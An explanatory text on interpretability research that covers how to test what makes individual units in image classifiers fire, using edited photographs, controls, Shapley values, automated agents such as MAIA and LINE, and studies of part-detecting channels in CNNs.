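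Researchers can think they have corrected a fault in a network when it remains, because they overlooked that the network also treats the absence of a feature as evidence. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a colourful patch beside it and no malignant one did. They then used an existing method to penalise the network for treating the patch as evidence that a lesion is benign. The resulting network recognised 88 per cent of malignant lesions without a patch but only 17 per cent of those with one, because it still treated the absence of a patch as evidence of malignancy. Penalising the network for this too raised its accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch to 43 per cent, still less than half its accuracy on those without one.

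## Testing causes by changing the input

Ranked photographs and optimised images can suggest that a dog unit depends on eyes, but testing this requires changing the eyes and measuring the activation again. The table lists five kinds of test, roughly in order of how much a clear result can establish.

| Test | Example | What a clear result can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover a part | Paint fur over the eyes | The unit needs something in that region of the photograph | The cover may itself affect the unit |
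| Transplant a part | Paste the eyes into another picture | The pasted pixels are enough to raise the activation there | The patch hides whatever was underneath |
| Draw a stimulus | Draw two dark discs, with and without highlights | A simple property raises the activation | Drawings look unlike photographs |
| Edit with a generative model | Have a program close the dog's eyelids | The unit needs a named feature in a realistic image | The program may change other things too |
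| Read the weights | Trace the unit's connections to earlier units | The route by which the feature acts | Someone has to identify the earlier units |

Covering part of a photograph tests whether that part is necessary for the unit to fire on that photograph, but the cover also adds something to the image. Hesse and colleagues point out that black pixels can have meaning in natural images, so it may be unclear whether a network responds to the black patch or to the loss of what was there. For example, a black patch on a dog's face looks a little like a nose.

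Transplanting part of one image into another tests whether that part is enough to change the unit's activation in its new setting. If a dog's eyes raise the activation even on a bare wall, the rest of the dog isn't necessary. If they raise it only on a dog's face, something else in the face is necessary too. Hesse and colleagues did this kind of transplant when they inserted suppressing patches to lower the activation.

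They also warn that replacing part of an image removes what was there before. Suppose a unit's activation is 8 on a photograph of a dog and falls to 1 when a cat's eyes replace the dog's. The drop may come from losing the dog's eyes, or the cat's eyes may suppress the unit. A third version of the photograph, with fur painted over the eyes, can separate these effects. If the unit's activation on this version is 3, losing the dog's eyes accounts for a drop of 5 and adding the cat's eyes for a further drop of 2.

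### Four versions of each photograph

To measure the effects of two features and how they combine, a researcher can make four versions of each photograph. In a constructed example, the researcher starts with 100 photographs of dogs. One version shows the eyes and the head. In another, fur covers the eyes. In a third, the background replaces everything in the head except the eyes, and in the last it replaces the eyes too. "Head" here means the rest of the head, so that it can be present without the eyes. The unit's mean activations are:

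| | Head present | Head absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Eyes present** | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| **Eyes absent** | 3.0 | 0.5 |

Each feature has two effects, one for each state of the other feature:

- The eyes add 8.0 − 3.0 = 5.0 when the head is present and 6.5 − 0.5 = 6.0 when it is absent, an average of 5.5.
- The head adds 8.0 − 6.5 = 1.5 when the eyes are present and 3.0 − 0.5 = 2.5 when they are absent, an average of 2.0.

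The unit therefore depends on both, but much more on the eyes. The effects also depend on each other. The interaction is the effect of the eyes with the head present minus their effect with it absent:

interaction = (8.0 − 3.0) − (6.5 − 0.5) = −1.0

A negative interaction means the two features together add less than the sum of what each adds alone. Here the sum is 6.0 + 2.5 = 8.5, but the activation rises by only 7.5, from 0.5 to 8.0. The eyes and the head may carry some of the same information for the unit, or the activation may be levelling off near its maximum.

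The average effects, 5.5 and 2.0, are also the features' Shapley values. These come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. The calculation adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each contributes:

| Order | Contribution of eyes | Contribution of head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes first, then head | 6.0 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Head first, then eyes | 5.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
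| Average (Shapley value) | 5.5 | 2.0 | 7.5 |

The Shapley values always add up to the difference between the version with every feature and the version with none. Removing one feature at a time from the complete photograph doesn't guarantee this, and here it gives 5.0 and 1.5, which add up to only 6.5. The same averaging works for parts of a network. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022) notes that the effect of disabling a neuron can depend on which other neurons are also disabled, and that Shapley values average over those cases.

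Like the average effects calculated earlier, Shapley values can hide how features combine. In an image that shows both eyes and outline, each feature has a Shapley value of 0.5 for all three earlier units. The interaction between the features distinguishes the units. It is 1 for E·H, which requires both features, −1 for max(E,H), which requires only one, and 0 for (E+H)/2, which adds their effects.

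With three or more features, the Shapley value is no longer a plain average over backgrounds. Suppose a unit outputs 1 if eyes, snout and ears are all present and 0 otherwise. The eyes change the output on only one of the four backgrounds, the one with both snout and ears, so their average effect is 1/4. If the features are added one at a time, the eyes change the output only when they come last, which happens in two of the six possible orders, so their Shapley value is 1/3. The Shapley values of the three features add up to 1, while their plain averages add up to 3/4. The number of input versions doubles with each feature, from four for two features to 1,024 for ten.

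### Controls for the edit itself

Covering the eyes lowered the activation from 8.0 to 3.0, but some of that drop might come from the cover itself. To check, the researcher paints a patch of the same size and texture over a furry part of the head away from the eyes. If this lowers the activation by 0.4, then 4.6 of the original 5.0 drop is specific to the eyes.

The subtraction assumes that the patch causes the same disturbance in both places, but the edge of a patch could matter more in the middle of the face than on the cheek. The control patch also hides fur, so the 0.4 could be an effect of hiding the fur. Repeating the control at several places on the head would show how much the disturbance varies.

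Another problem is that the complete photograph is the only one of the four versions that hasn't been edited. Giving it a sham edit, which cuts out the eyes and pastes them back in the same place, would leave all four versions with similar seams. Surgeons similarly use sham operations to separate the effect of a treatment from the effect of being operated on.

The researcher should also calculate the drop separately for each photograph before averaging. Some dogs may activate the unit far more than others, but comparing each photograph with its own edited copy removes that variation. If the individual drops have a standard deviation of 2.0, the standard error of the average over 100 photographs is 2.0 ÷ √100 = 0.2, which is small compared with a drop of 5.0. Covering the eyes may still have no effect in some group of photographs, so the spread of the drops is also worth reporting.

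### Drawn shapes and the weights behind them

Photographs rarely allow a researcher to change one simple property at a time. With a drawing program, the researcher can draw plain discs, vary their darkness, size, spacing and number independently, and see which of these properties affect an eye unit. If two plain discs make the unit fire strongly, it doesn't need real eyes to fire. If they don't, the result is harder to interpret, because the unit may respond to eyes only when there is fur or a face around them.

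This method works best for early layers, where units respond to simple shapes. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) examined units in InceptionV1 that respond to curved edges. Besides using feature visualisations and dataset examples, the researchers tested the units on drawings of curves that varied in orientation and curvature. Each unit responded most strongly to curves at a particular orientation, and its activation fell gradually as the curve was rotated away from that orientation. The drawings contained no tyres, cups or other objects that could have explained the response.

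The weights provide separate evidence. *Zoom In* reports that the curve units receive positive weights from earlier units for lines and simpler curves, arranged along the path of the preferred curve, and negative weights from units for the opposite orientation, as a curve detector should. It also reports that units with weights set by hand to this pattern behaved much like the originals. The drawings show that curves are enough to make the units fire, and the weights explain why they respond to one orientation and not the opposite one.

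Weights can also explain where an edit's effect comes from. Suppose the dog unit in the constructed example has two relevant inputs, an earlier eye unit with a weight of 1.15 and an earlier unit for sharp edges with a weight of −0.5. Painting fur over the eyes has these effects:

- The eye unit falls from 4.0 to 0, which lowers the dog unit's activation by 4.0 × 1.15 = 4.6.
- The edge unit rises by 0.8 because of the patch's seams, which lowers the dog unit's activation by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

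The total equals the observed drop of 5.0. If the patch on the cheek also raises the edge unit by 0.8 and changes nothing else, the control's drop of 0.4 came from the seams, not the loss of fur. This accounting is exact as long as the dog unit's weighted sum stays positive, because ReLU leaves positive sums unchanged.

However, this explanation depends on correctly identifying the "eye unit". If that unit responds to any dark round spot, then a dark round spot can also help activate the dog unit. Researchers would have to test the "eye unit" in the same way, and then the units that feed it. This chain of tests is short for a curve unit in an early layer, but for a dog unit it passes through many layers with hundreds of inputs each, and may include earlier units whose function nobody can identify.

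### Generating a concept and removing it

Image generators make it possible to test a unit with realistic pictures of almost anything. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, use this to score the text labels that other programs give to units. They give the label to a generator, such as Stable Diffusion XL, and make a set of images. They then compare the unit's activations on these images with its activations on control photographs from many classes, using two scores:

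AUC = (pairs in which the generated image activates the unit more) ÷ (all pairs of one generated and one control image)

MAD = (mean on generated images − mean on control images) ÷ (standard deviation on control images)

AUC, the area under a curve used to assess classifiers, is 1 if every generated image activates the unit more strongly than every control image, and about 0.5 if the label is unrelated to the unit. MAD, the mean activation difference, measures how much more strongly the generated images activate the unit on average.

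Kopf and colleagues checked the scores on output units, where the correct label is the class name. In each of four networks, the correct names averaged an AUC of 0.98 or 0.99 over 50 units, while random names averaged 0.44 to 0.49. Generated images activated the units slightly more than photographs of the same class, but the two ranges overlapped heavily. The networks therefore seem to respond to these generated images much as they do to photographs.

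A random class name is much easier to reject as a label than something that correlates with the true cause. Suppose a hidden unit fires only on eyes, but someone has labelled it "dog's head". A generator trained on ordinary photographs will draw nearly all its dogs' heads with eyes. If 97 per cent of them have eyes and 1 per cent of the control photographs make the unit fire, the AUC is 0.97 × 0.99 ≈ 0.96. The correct label would score 1 × 0.99 = 0.99. With 50 generated images, that difference is due to one or two pictures without eyes.

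Generating images of a concept therefore tests whether the concept, together with whatever the generator tends to draw around it, is enough to activate the unit. It doesn't show whether the unit can fire without the concept. Like precision, the scores also fail to rule out labels that are too narrow, such as "poodle" for a unit that responds to all dogs. Oikarinen and colleagues ran two checks and found that AUC and MAD each fail at least one of them and shouldn't be relied on alone.

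Low scores can be misleading too. MILAN, a program trained to describe a unit's top images, had average AUCs between 0.44 and 0.65 on the hidden units of six networks. Its labels included "white areas", "similar patterns" and "nothing". Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that such labels are hard for a generator to draw, so some of them may have scored too low.

Removing an object instead tests whether it is necessary for the unit to fire. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses both methods. It first searches for a label by generating images. A language model proposes a concept based on the scores of earlier ones, Stable Diffusion XL draws five images of it, and the unit's average activation on those images becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds and a final attempt to summarise the best results, the program returns the highest-scoring concept.

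For unit 1255 in the last pooled layer of ResNet-50, the search started with "pool table", which scored 0.88, and "dumbbell", which scored 0.72. In the third round, "weightlifting" scored 1.46. "Flat surface" scored 0.11 and "iron" 0.23, so neither simpler idea explains the response, at least as the generator drew it. Zaigrajew and colleagues note that the language model then stayed with weightlifting and did not explore other things that might activate the unit.

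In one experiment, researchers tested labels by instructing Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, an image-editing model, to remove the labelled object from photographs that strongly activated a unit. Removing a volcano lowered the activation of unit 1564 to nearly zero, and removing a steam train did the same for unit 549. A unit labelled "barometer" also responded less when the model altered or removed the barometer.

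The rest of each scene stayed largely the same, so these results show that the units' firing depended on something the editor removed along with the object. They don't show which property mattered, since a volcano's slopes, crater and smoke all disappear together. A further edit could remove only the smoke and keep the mountain.

The results in the appendix to *LINE* are less consistent. The editor failed to remove the object from two of the photographs shown for unit 168 and from one for unit 1099. For unit 489, most of the edits worked, but the activation rose in one of the six photographs. The editor sometimes altered unrelated parts of the scene, so someone had to inspect the results. When Zaigrajew and colleagues increased the number of edited images, they noticed that the editor sometimes returned images at a different resolution, which they warn can lower activations artificially.

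They present individual cases and give no average drop across units. They also report no control edit, such as using the same program to remove a tree from the volcano scene. If the activation stayed high without the tree, the drop to nearly zero could not be due to the change in resolution or the redrawing of the scene.

Removal and generation tests can give different results. They would for the earlier units E·H, where eyes are necessary but not sufficient, and max(E,H), where eyes are sufficient but not necessary. The four versions of a photograph include both kinds of test.

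### Agents that design the experiments

A person can think of these edits for a few units, but a network may have thousands. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAIA, a system that uses GPT-4V, a model that accepts images and text, to propose explanations and test them. The model writes short programs that call tools to find the 15 dataset images that most activate a unit, generate new images, edit existing ones and measure the unit's response. In the published examples, MAIA compared a bow tie on a pet with one on a child, and added antelope horns to a horse.

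Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 artificial units with known behaviour to measure its accuracy. Some responded to one concept, some to either of two concepts, and some to one concept only if another was present, such as a dog with a leash. The last kind is a good test because the top images would all show dogs on leashes without revealing that the leash matters.

Human judges saw the true description of an artificial unit and two proposed ones, and chose the better match. They preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's 73 per cent of the time and to a human expert's 53 per cent of the time. They preferred the experts' descriptions to MILAN's 83 per cent of the time. The experts had used the same tools as MAIA on a quarter of the units. The artificial units relied on a program that detects named objects, so they could only respond to things with clear names, and real units may be harder to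 describe.

A second experiment tested whether MAIA could tell causes from correlates in a trained network. The network had learned to recognise four breeds of dog from generated images in which each breed usually appeared against one kind of background. The test images had different backgrounds. MAIA examined 50 of the network's units and selected 22 that seemed to respond to a breed whatever the background.

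| Units used by the classifier | Accuracy on the test images |
|---|---|
| All 50 units | 77.9% |
| 22 chosen at random | 70.5% |
| 22 chosen by an automatic method that favours few units | 75.7% |
| 22 chosen by MAIA | 83.7% |

This is better evidence than a judge's opinion, because a unit that responded to grass instead of a breed would have done badly on the new backgrounds. But it doesn't show which part of the dog each unit depended on.

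Rott Shaham and colleagues report that MAIA also made mistakes that human experimenters make, such as confirmation bias and drawing conclusions from too few images. They say a person still has to supervise it. As a partial remedy, MAIA can ask a fresh copy of GPT-4V, which hasn't been given the current hypothesis, to describe the images. The image tools also sometimes failed to follow instructions, so the researchers told MAIA to request replacements instead of removals, such as changing a bow tie into a plain shirt. A request to close a dog's eyes is clearer than a request to remove them, but it also adds eyelids.

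Experiments of this kind are expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reran MAIA with a newer model, GPT-4o, at a cost of about $65 for 100 units of ResNet-50 and $116 for 100 neurons of a vision transformer. The first run left about 10 of the ResNet units and 20 of the transformer neurons without a description. Several other models failed because they couldn't write working code or lost track of the images. Because of the expense, *AnyBottle* (2026) proposes choosing a handful of important features first and running MAIA only on those. Zaigrajew and colleagues criticise MAIA and OpenMAIA, a 2025 version built from open-source models, as large, complex and hard to follow. They offer LINE's fixed loop as a simpler alternative.

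Models have improved greatly since these experiments, so the coding failures are probably out of date. The design of the tests matters more. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, added a step in which the agent checks its conclusion by generating images that should score high and others that should score low. If the average scores aren't far enough apart, it revises the explanation and starts again. It can do this up to ten times, but most runs stop after two to four.

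In one case, the agent concluded that a network recognised teddy bears better in educational settings. When it generated new images, those showing a child interacting with the bear scored highest, whether or not the setting was a classroom, so the setting had only been correlated with the child's presence. Li and colleagues tested the agent on 130 models, each built to depend on a known attribute such as colour, background or a nearby object, and its accuracy improved with each round of reflection.

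Even this step can mistake a correlate for the cause. Suppose a unit depends on eyes, but the agent is testing the hypothesis "dog's head". The average activation would be high for generated heads and low for dogs seen from behind, so the agent could wrongly conclude that the unit responds to dogs' heads. It would find the mistake only if it also generated heads with closed or hidden eyes.

### Replacing words in a sentence

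Agents can run similar tests on language models by changing the text. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, describe an agent that proposes competing explanations of a unit and tests them with prompts designed to distinguish them. On Gemma 2 models, its explanations were better than those from a single attempt. The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), which studies components of language models, states three to five plausible hypotheses before choosing its next experiments. Considering several explanations should make confirmation bias less likely.

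Suppose the sentences that most activate a neuron all mention dogs' eyes. A researcher could replace one word at a time and measure the activation at the last word. The activations here are invented:

| Sentence | Activation |
|---|---|
| The vet examined the dog's eyes | 6.0 |
| The vet examined the cat's eyes | 5.8 |
| The vet examined the dog's ears | 1.2 |
| The vet examined the cat's ears | 1.0 |

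Changing "eyes" to "ears" lowers the activation by 4.8 for both animals, while changing "dog" to "cat" lowers it by 0.2. The neuron hardly depends on whether the animal is a dog, even though the sentences that activated it most were about dogs.

The neuron might still respond to either the word "eyes" or its meaning. "The cook removed the potato's eyes" uses the word in a different sense, and "The vet examined the dog's pupils" replaces it with a word close in meaning. If the neuron activated strongly on the first sentence and weakly on the second, that would suggest it responds to the word. Testing several other words in place of "ears", such as "paws" and "teeth", would help check that "ears" itself doesn't suppress the neuron.

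Text is easier to edit cleanly than a photograph, because all four sentences about the vet are ordinary English and differ only in the changed word. But most current language models process text from left to right, so changing a word can't affect an activation measured at an earlier word. A replacement can also split into more pieces than the original word, which shifts every later word by one or more positions.

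### When an edited image looks unlike a photograph

The main objection to all these tests is that an edited image may be unlike anything in the network's training data. Photographs rarely show a dog with a square of fur over its eyes, or a pair of eyes without a head. The unit's response to such an image may reveal how the network handles strange pictures but little about why the unit fires on ordinary ones.

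Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) study the same problem in experiments that change a network's internal activations. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, they show that combining parts of natural activations can produce an unnatural result. Suppose the natural states of two neurons fill a circle of radius r, with one state r to the right of the centre and another r above the centre. Combining the first neuron's value from the state on the right with the second neuron's value from the state above gives a state r√2 from the centre, outside the circle. Likewise, combining the eyes from one real photograph with the head from another can produce a face that no photograph would show.

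Grant and colleagues found such departures from natural activations with three common methods, but they argue that a departure does no harm if the later computation ignores it. If h is the natural state, v the unwanted change and W the weights of the next layer, then

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh whenever Wv = 0

For example, a filter with weights of −1, 0 and 1 gives the same output after an edit that brightens all three of its pixels equally, because its output depends only on the difference between the first pixel and the last.

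Other departures from natural inputs activate paths through the network that natural inputs don't, and can produce the result the experimenter expected. For example, suppose an experimenter covers a dog's eyes with a patch. If the patch's edges activate an edge unit that suppresses the dog unit, the dog unit's activation will fall even if it doesn't respond to eyes. An experimenter who looked only for a drop would take this as confirmation that it does.

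A matched control is the most direct answer, since a patch on the cheek has similar seams. Using several replacements with different faults is another. The table continues the constructed example, in which the activation on the original photographs is 8.0:

| How the eyes disappear | Activation | Drop | Drop from the same edit on the cheek | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painted fur | 3.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 4.6 |
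| Blurring | 3.7 | 4.3 | 0.2 | 4.1 |
| Grey square | 2.1 | 5.9 | 1.4 | 4.5 |
| Redrawing by a generative model | 3.4 | 4.6 | 0.1 | 4.5 |

The raw drops range from 4.3 to 5.9, but after subtracting the control they range only from 4.1 to 4.6. The four methods have little in common apart from hiding the eyes, so their separate faults are unlikely to have all produced the same result. If the results had disagreed, the researcher would have needed to find out what each method changed. A much smaller drop from blurring, for instance, could mean that two dark smudges are enough to make the unit fire.

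A dose-response curve is a further check. Pharmacologists give different amounts of a drug to see whether its effect grows with the dose, and a researcher can cover different shares of the eyes in the same way:

| Share of the eyes covered | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit that responds to eyes | 8.0 | 6.9 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Unit disturbed by the cover | 8.0 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 3.0 |

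Both units have the same activation with the eyes fully covered, but for the second, nearly all of the drop (4.5 of 5.0) comes as soon as a quarter of the eyes is covered. That suggests the unit is reacting to the patch itself. This isn't conclusive, because a unit that depends on eyes can have a threshold that makes covering the first quarter matter more than covering the rest. If small patches on the cheek also cause a sudden drop, the patch is the more likely explanation.

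None of these checks provides a neutral way to remove a feature. The measured effect is always the difference between eyes and a particular replacement, and researchers can't try every replacement. Automated edits are also hard to check in a large study, which needs thousands of them, because Zaigrajew and colleagues describe failures that a person had to spot by looking.

It is also unclear how natural an edited image needs to be. Grant and colleagues reduced the problem for internal activations by adding a training penalty that keeps altered states close to natural ones, but they describe this as only an initial solution. For edited photographs, researchers could compare earlier layers, as Geirhos and colleagues did for feature visualisations, and discard edits that the network processes very differently from ordinary images. But a whole-layer measure could miss a change in the few units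 that feed the dog unit. It would also discard some of the rare combinations, such as eyes without a head, that distinguish one cause from another.

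## Evidence on eyes, heads and other parts in object classifiers

Researchers have studied how units in trained networks respond to eyes, heads, wheels and other object parts in photographs. A study may show that a unit tends to fire when a part is present, that it responds at the part's position, or that changing the part changes the unit's activation. Only the last is evidence that the part is a cause of the activation, and the largest studies mostly measured presence or position.

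### Matching channels to labelled parts

Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, tested how well the channels of AlexNet, an early image classifier, match 105 labelled parts of 16 kinds of object. They used a version of the network with extra training in detecting objects. For each part, they did the following:

1. Run photographs of the object, cropped closely around it, through the network.
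2. Treat every peak in a channel's activation map as a guess at the part's position.
3. Turn each guess into a box, using a formula fitted to the labelled parts.
4. Count the guess as correct if the box and the part's true box have an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.4.
5. Calculate the channel's average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that is high only if the channel finds most instances of the part with few false alarms.
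6. Search for combinations of channels that score higher than any single one.

In layer 5, the last convolutional layer, the best single channel for each part had a mean score of 19.0, or 6.1 without the fitted formula in step 3. Combining channels raised the mean score to 24.2.

The number of parts with a matching channel or combination of channels depends on the standard. In layer 5, 34 of the 105 parts had a combination that scored above 30. If false alarms don't count, 71 parts had a combination that found more than half of their instances. In a separate test, annotators looked at the ten images of each kind of object that most activated each channel, and judged that 59 of the parts had a matching channel. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers may have overestimated how well channels match parts because they, too, looked at only a few strong activations.

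On average, for each kind of object, the annotators matched 7 per cent of the channels to a part, 3 per cent to a background such as grass, and 10 per cent to something else, such as a colour or several parts together. For dogs, they labelled one channel "area between eyes and nose". They could not name a consistent theme for most channels.

Another channel responded to wheels on cars, legs on cows and paws on cats. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that the three parts may share a property people don't notice. All three are near the ground, so one test would be to paste a wheel onto the roof of a car and see if the channel still responds.

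The results for cats show a contrast between eyes and heads. The table gives the average precision of the best combination in each layer:

| Part | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 16.8 | 21.2 | 36.6 | 45.6 | 59.1 |
| Ear | 2.5 | 4.7 | 10.6 | 15.8 | 20.3 |
| Eye | 0.6 | 12.0 | 10.8 | 4.3 | 5.6 |

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues accept any channel as a part detector if it fires consistently at the same position relative to the part. A channel in layer 5 that depends only on a cat's eyes could therefore score well as a head detector. Its peaks would always fall in about the same place on the head, so the formula could learn to draw a box around the whole head. Because the score is evidence of where a channel fires and not of what makes it fire, it doesn't establish that the network detects eyes early and heads later, or that the late channels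 depend on the whole head.

The scoring also penalises the same position error more heavily for small parts. Suppose a box is the right size but 7 pixels too far to one side. For a head 96 pixels wide, the IoU is (96 − 7) ÷ (96 + 7) ≈ 0.86. For an eye 16 pixels wide, it is (16 − 7) ÷ (16 + 7) ≈ 0.39, which counts as a miss. This may partly explain why a part's score correlated at 0.7 with its size relative to the object.

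### Removing a part and removing a channel

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also blacked out each object's labelled parts in the photographs, one at a time, and measured how far the network's score for the object fell. Heads mattered most for cats, wings for birds and wheels for bicycles. Torsos mattered a lot for horses and cows but less for cats and dogs, perhaps because photographs of pets are often close-ups that leave out the body.

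This result is evidence about what causes the network's final answer, not what causes a hidden channel to fire. Researchers could test hidden channels with the same edited photographs by recording the channels' activations before and after each edit. Blacking out the head also removes the eyes, so even for the final answer, the result doesn't show which of them mattered. It also doesn't account for size. The correlation between a part's size and its effect was 0.87, so a fair test of the head would also black out an equal area elsewhere on the cat.

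A further experiment switched off channels in layer 5 and left the photographs unchanged. On average, nine of the 256 channels had a large effect on the score for a given kind of object. Switching off those nine lowered the average score of 69.2 by 48.6, while switching off all the others lowered it by 28.8. Annotators had matched 40 per cent of the influential channels to a part, compared with 7 per cent of all channels. The channels that matter most for recognising an object are therefore more likely to match its parts, but this doesn't show what makes them fire.

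### Objects and parts in a scene classifier

The parts that a network's channels match depend on its training. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found a mean score of 18.1 in layer 5 of a version of AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, compared with 24.2 for the version trained on objects.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, examined another scene classifier, VGG-16, which had learned 365 kinds of scene. They labelled its units with Network Dissection, the method based on overlap, using a program that marks 1,825 concepts in images. The table shows how many different concepts had at least one matching unit in two of the layers:

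| Layer | Object classes | Parts | Materials | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5_1 | 28 | 25 | 9 | 8 |
| conv5_3 (last convolutional layer) | 51 | 22 | 12 | 8 |

The number of parts peaked two layers before the end, and the number of object classes was highest in the last layer, as one would expect if the network builds objects from parts. But later units also have larger receptive fields, which could raise their overlap with whole objects even if each unit depends on only one part.

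Bau and colleagues also switched off units and measured the effect on the network's answers. The four units that mattered most for "ski resort" were labelled snow, mountains, houses and trees. With these switched off, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4 to 64.0 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The experiment shows that the network uses these units to recognise ski resorts, but it doesn't show that snow makes the "snow" unit fire. That unit might respond to any large white area, and switching it off could still affect ski resorts more than most scenes.

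Bau and colleagues point out that the direction of cause and effect is reversed in an image generator, because its units act before the image exists. When they switched off 20 "tree" units in a network that generates pictures of churches, more than half of the tree pixels disappeared, so those units were a cause of the trees.

### Whether hidden units detect objects at all

Unit 150 in the scene classifier matched aeroplanes. Bau and colleagues tested it on ImageNet photographs, which the network had not seen in training. A threshold on the unit's activation separated aeroplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6 per cent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of aeroplanes above the threshold and the share of other images below it.

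This figure does not account for how rare aeroplanes are in ImageNet, where they make up two of the 1,000 classes, or about 200 of every 100,000 images. If 85.6 per cent of aeroplane images are above the threshold and 85.6 per cent of other images are below it, then about 171 aeroplane images are above the threshold, but so are about 14,400 of the other 99,800 images. Only about 1.2 per cent of the images above the threshold would then show an aeroplane.

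Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, argue that problems like this make "object detector" the wrong name for hidden units. They calculated several measures for thousands of units in AlexNet, using the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. The table gives the results for unit 1199 in the layer fc6, which seemed to detect monarch butterflies:

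| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of the 60 most activating images that show monarchs | 0.98 |
| Class selectivity: (mean for monarchs − mean for others) ÷ (sum of the two means) | 0.92 |
| Share of the 1,241 monarch images that are in the top 60 | 0.05 |
| Informedness: share of monarchs above the best threshold + share of others below it − 1 | 0.82 |
| Share of the images above that threshold that do not show monarchs | over 0.99 |

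A class selectivity of 0.92 means the unit's average activation was 24 times as high for monarch images as for other images ((1 + 0.92) ÷ (1 − 0.92) = 24). Yet 72 monarch images didn't activate the unit at all.

The last figure in the table looks so bad largely because monarchs are rare. Even a threshold that admitted 95 per cent of monarchs and only 10 per cent of other images would let through 1,179 monarchs and about 72,000 other images, so 98 per cent of the images admitted would be false alarms. The wide spread of activations among the monarchs is a stronger reason to doubt the name. Gale and colleagues conclude that the unit responds to unknown features that occur more often in monarchs than in other classes, which makes being a monarch only a correlate of the unit's firing.

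Measures of class selectivity don't rule out detectors of parts. A unit that fired on every visible eye, and on nothing else, would fire on photographs of dogs, cats, birds and people. Its false alarms would make it a poor detector of any one class, even though it detected eyes perfectly. To test such a unit, a researcher would need images with labelled eyes.

Gale and colleagues also tested optimised images, which they made with a generator trained to produce realistic pictures. Participants saw 100 images for one unit at a time and decided whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80 per cent of participants said yes for 59.3 per cent of output units, but for only 4.3 per cent of channels in the last convolutional layer.

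Channel 183 in that layer was one of the few exceptions, and people said its images showed dogs. The photograph that activated it most was of a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest average activation was "monitor" (a computer screen). One guess is that the channel responds to dark, glossy surfaces, since flat-coated retrievers have shiny coats that are usually black. Recolouring the dog, or photographing a screen with a pale matt cover, could test this. The most activating photograph and the highest class average suggest different causes, and neither isolates a feature of the dog.

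### Dog heads and cars in the weights

The connections between units provide a different kind of evidence. Olah and colleagues describe two mirrored pathways in InceptionV1, one for dogs' heads facing left and one for those facing right. Over three layers, each pathway combines features of heads in one orientation and suppresses the other pathway. Later units respond to heads facing either way.

In a simplified version of this arrangement, let l be the evidence for a head facing left and r the evidence for one facing right. One unit calculates max(0, l − r), another calculates max(0, r − l), and a third adds their outputs. A head facing in either direction gives the third unit an activation of 1. If the image is edited so that there is equally strong evidence for both directions in the same place, both differences are zero, and so is the third unit's activation. This suppression can be seen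 in the weights but not in the unit's responses to photographs of ordinary dogs.

The weights also depend on position. Olah and colleagues point out that the network treats the two orientations separately, though it could have detected just a jumble of eyes, fur and snouts. Units for a head with a neck respond to the head only on the correct side. A car unit in layer mixed4c detects windows at the top of its field and wheels at the bottom.

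Weights can show whether a unit requires all the parts or just adds them up. Suppose a car unit has a weight of 1 for windows at the top and a weight of 1 for wheels at the bottom. If its bias is −1, a whole car gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and wheels alone give 1 − 1 = 0, so the unit requires both. If its bias is 0, a whole car gives 2 and wheels alone give 1, so wheels are enough to make it fire. The top photographs would show whole cars in both cases.

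The weights are stronger evidence than pictures because they are part of the mechanism that produces the activation, regardless of what tends to appear together in photographs of dogs. But as with the constructed dog unit, the explanation depends on how accurately the earlier units are named.

The first five layers of InceptionV1 contain both eye detectors and crude detectors for very small heads, according to a companion article summarised in Dynamically Typed, a machine learning newsletter. The network therefore starts detecting heads before it has finished detecting eyes, and a later dog-head unit may receive evidence from both kinds of detector.

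An input can also have a large weight and still be a minor cause of a unit's firing. Suppose an eye unit has a weight of 2 but an activation of only 0.1 on typical photographs of dogs, while a fur unit has a weight of 0.5 and an activation of 4. The eye unit contributes 0.2 and the fur unit contributes 2.0. A researcher needs activations as well as weights to find out how much the eyes matter in practice.

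Olah and colleagues planned to test their account of the dog-head circuit by editing its weights. They don't report removing the eyes from photographs, which would test whether the visible eyes affect the dog-head units.

In the layer after the car unit, the network spreads its response to cars over several units that mainly seem to detect dogs. Olah and colleagues suggest that this saves units, because cars and dogs seldom appear together. The overlap further complicates the labels, because either a dog's eyes or a car's wheels could make such a unit fire.

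### Neurons that respond to faces

Neuroscientists similarly debate whether "face neurons" in monkeys, which fire more strongly for faces than for other objects, detect faces as such or respond to visual features that faces usually have. These neurons also respond, though usually less strongly, to clocks and round fruit. Neurons in one early face-selective area, the posterior lateral patch, respond to single eyes.

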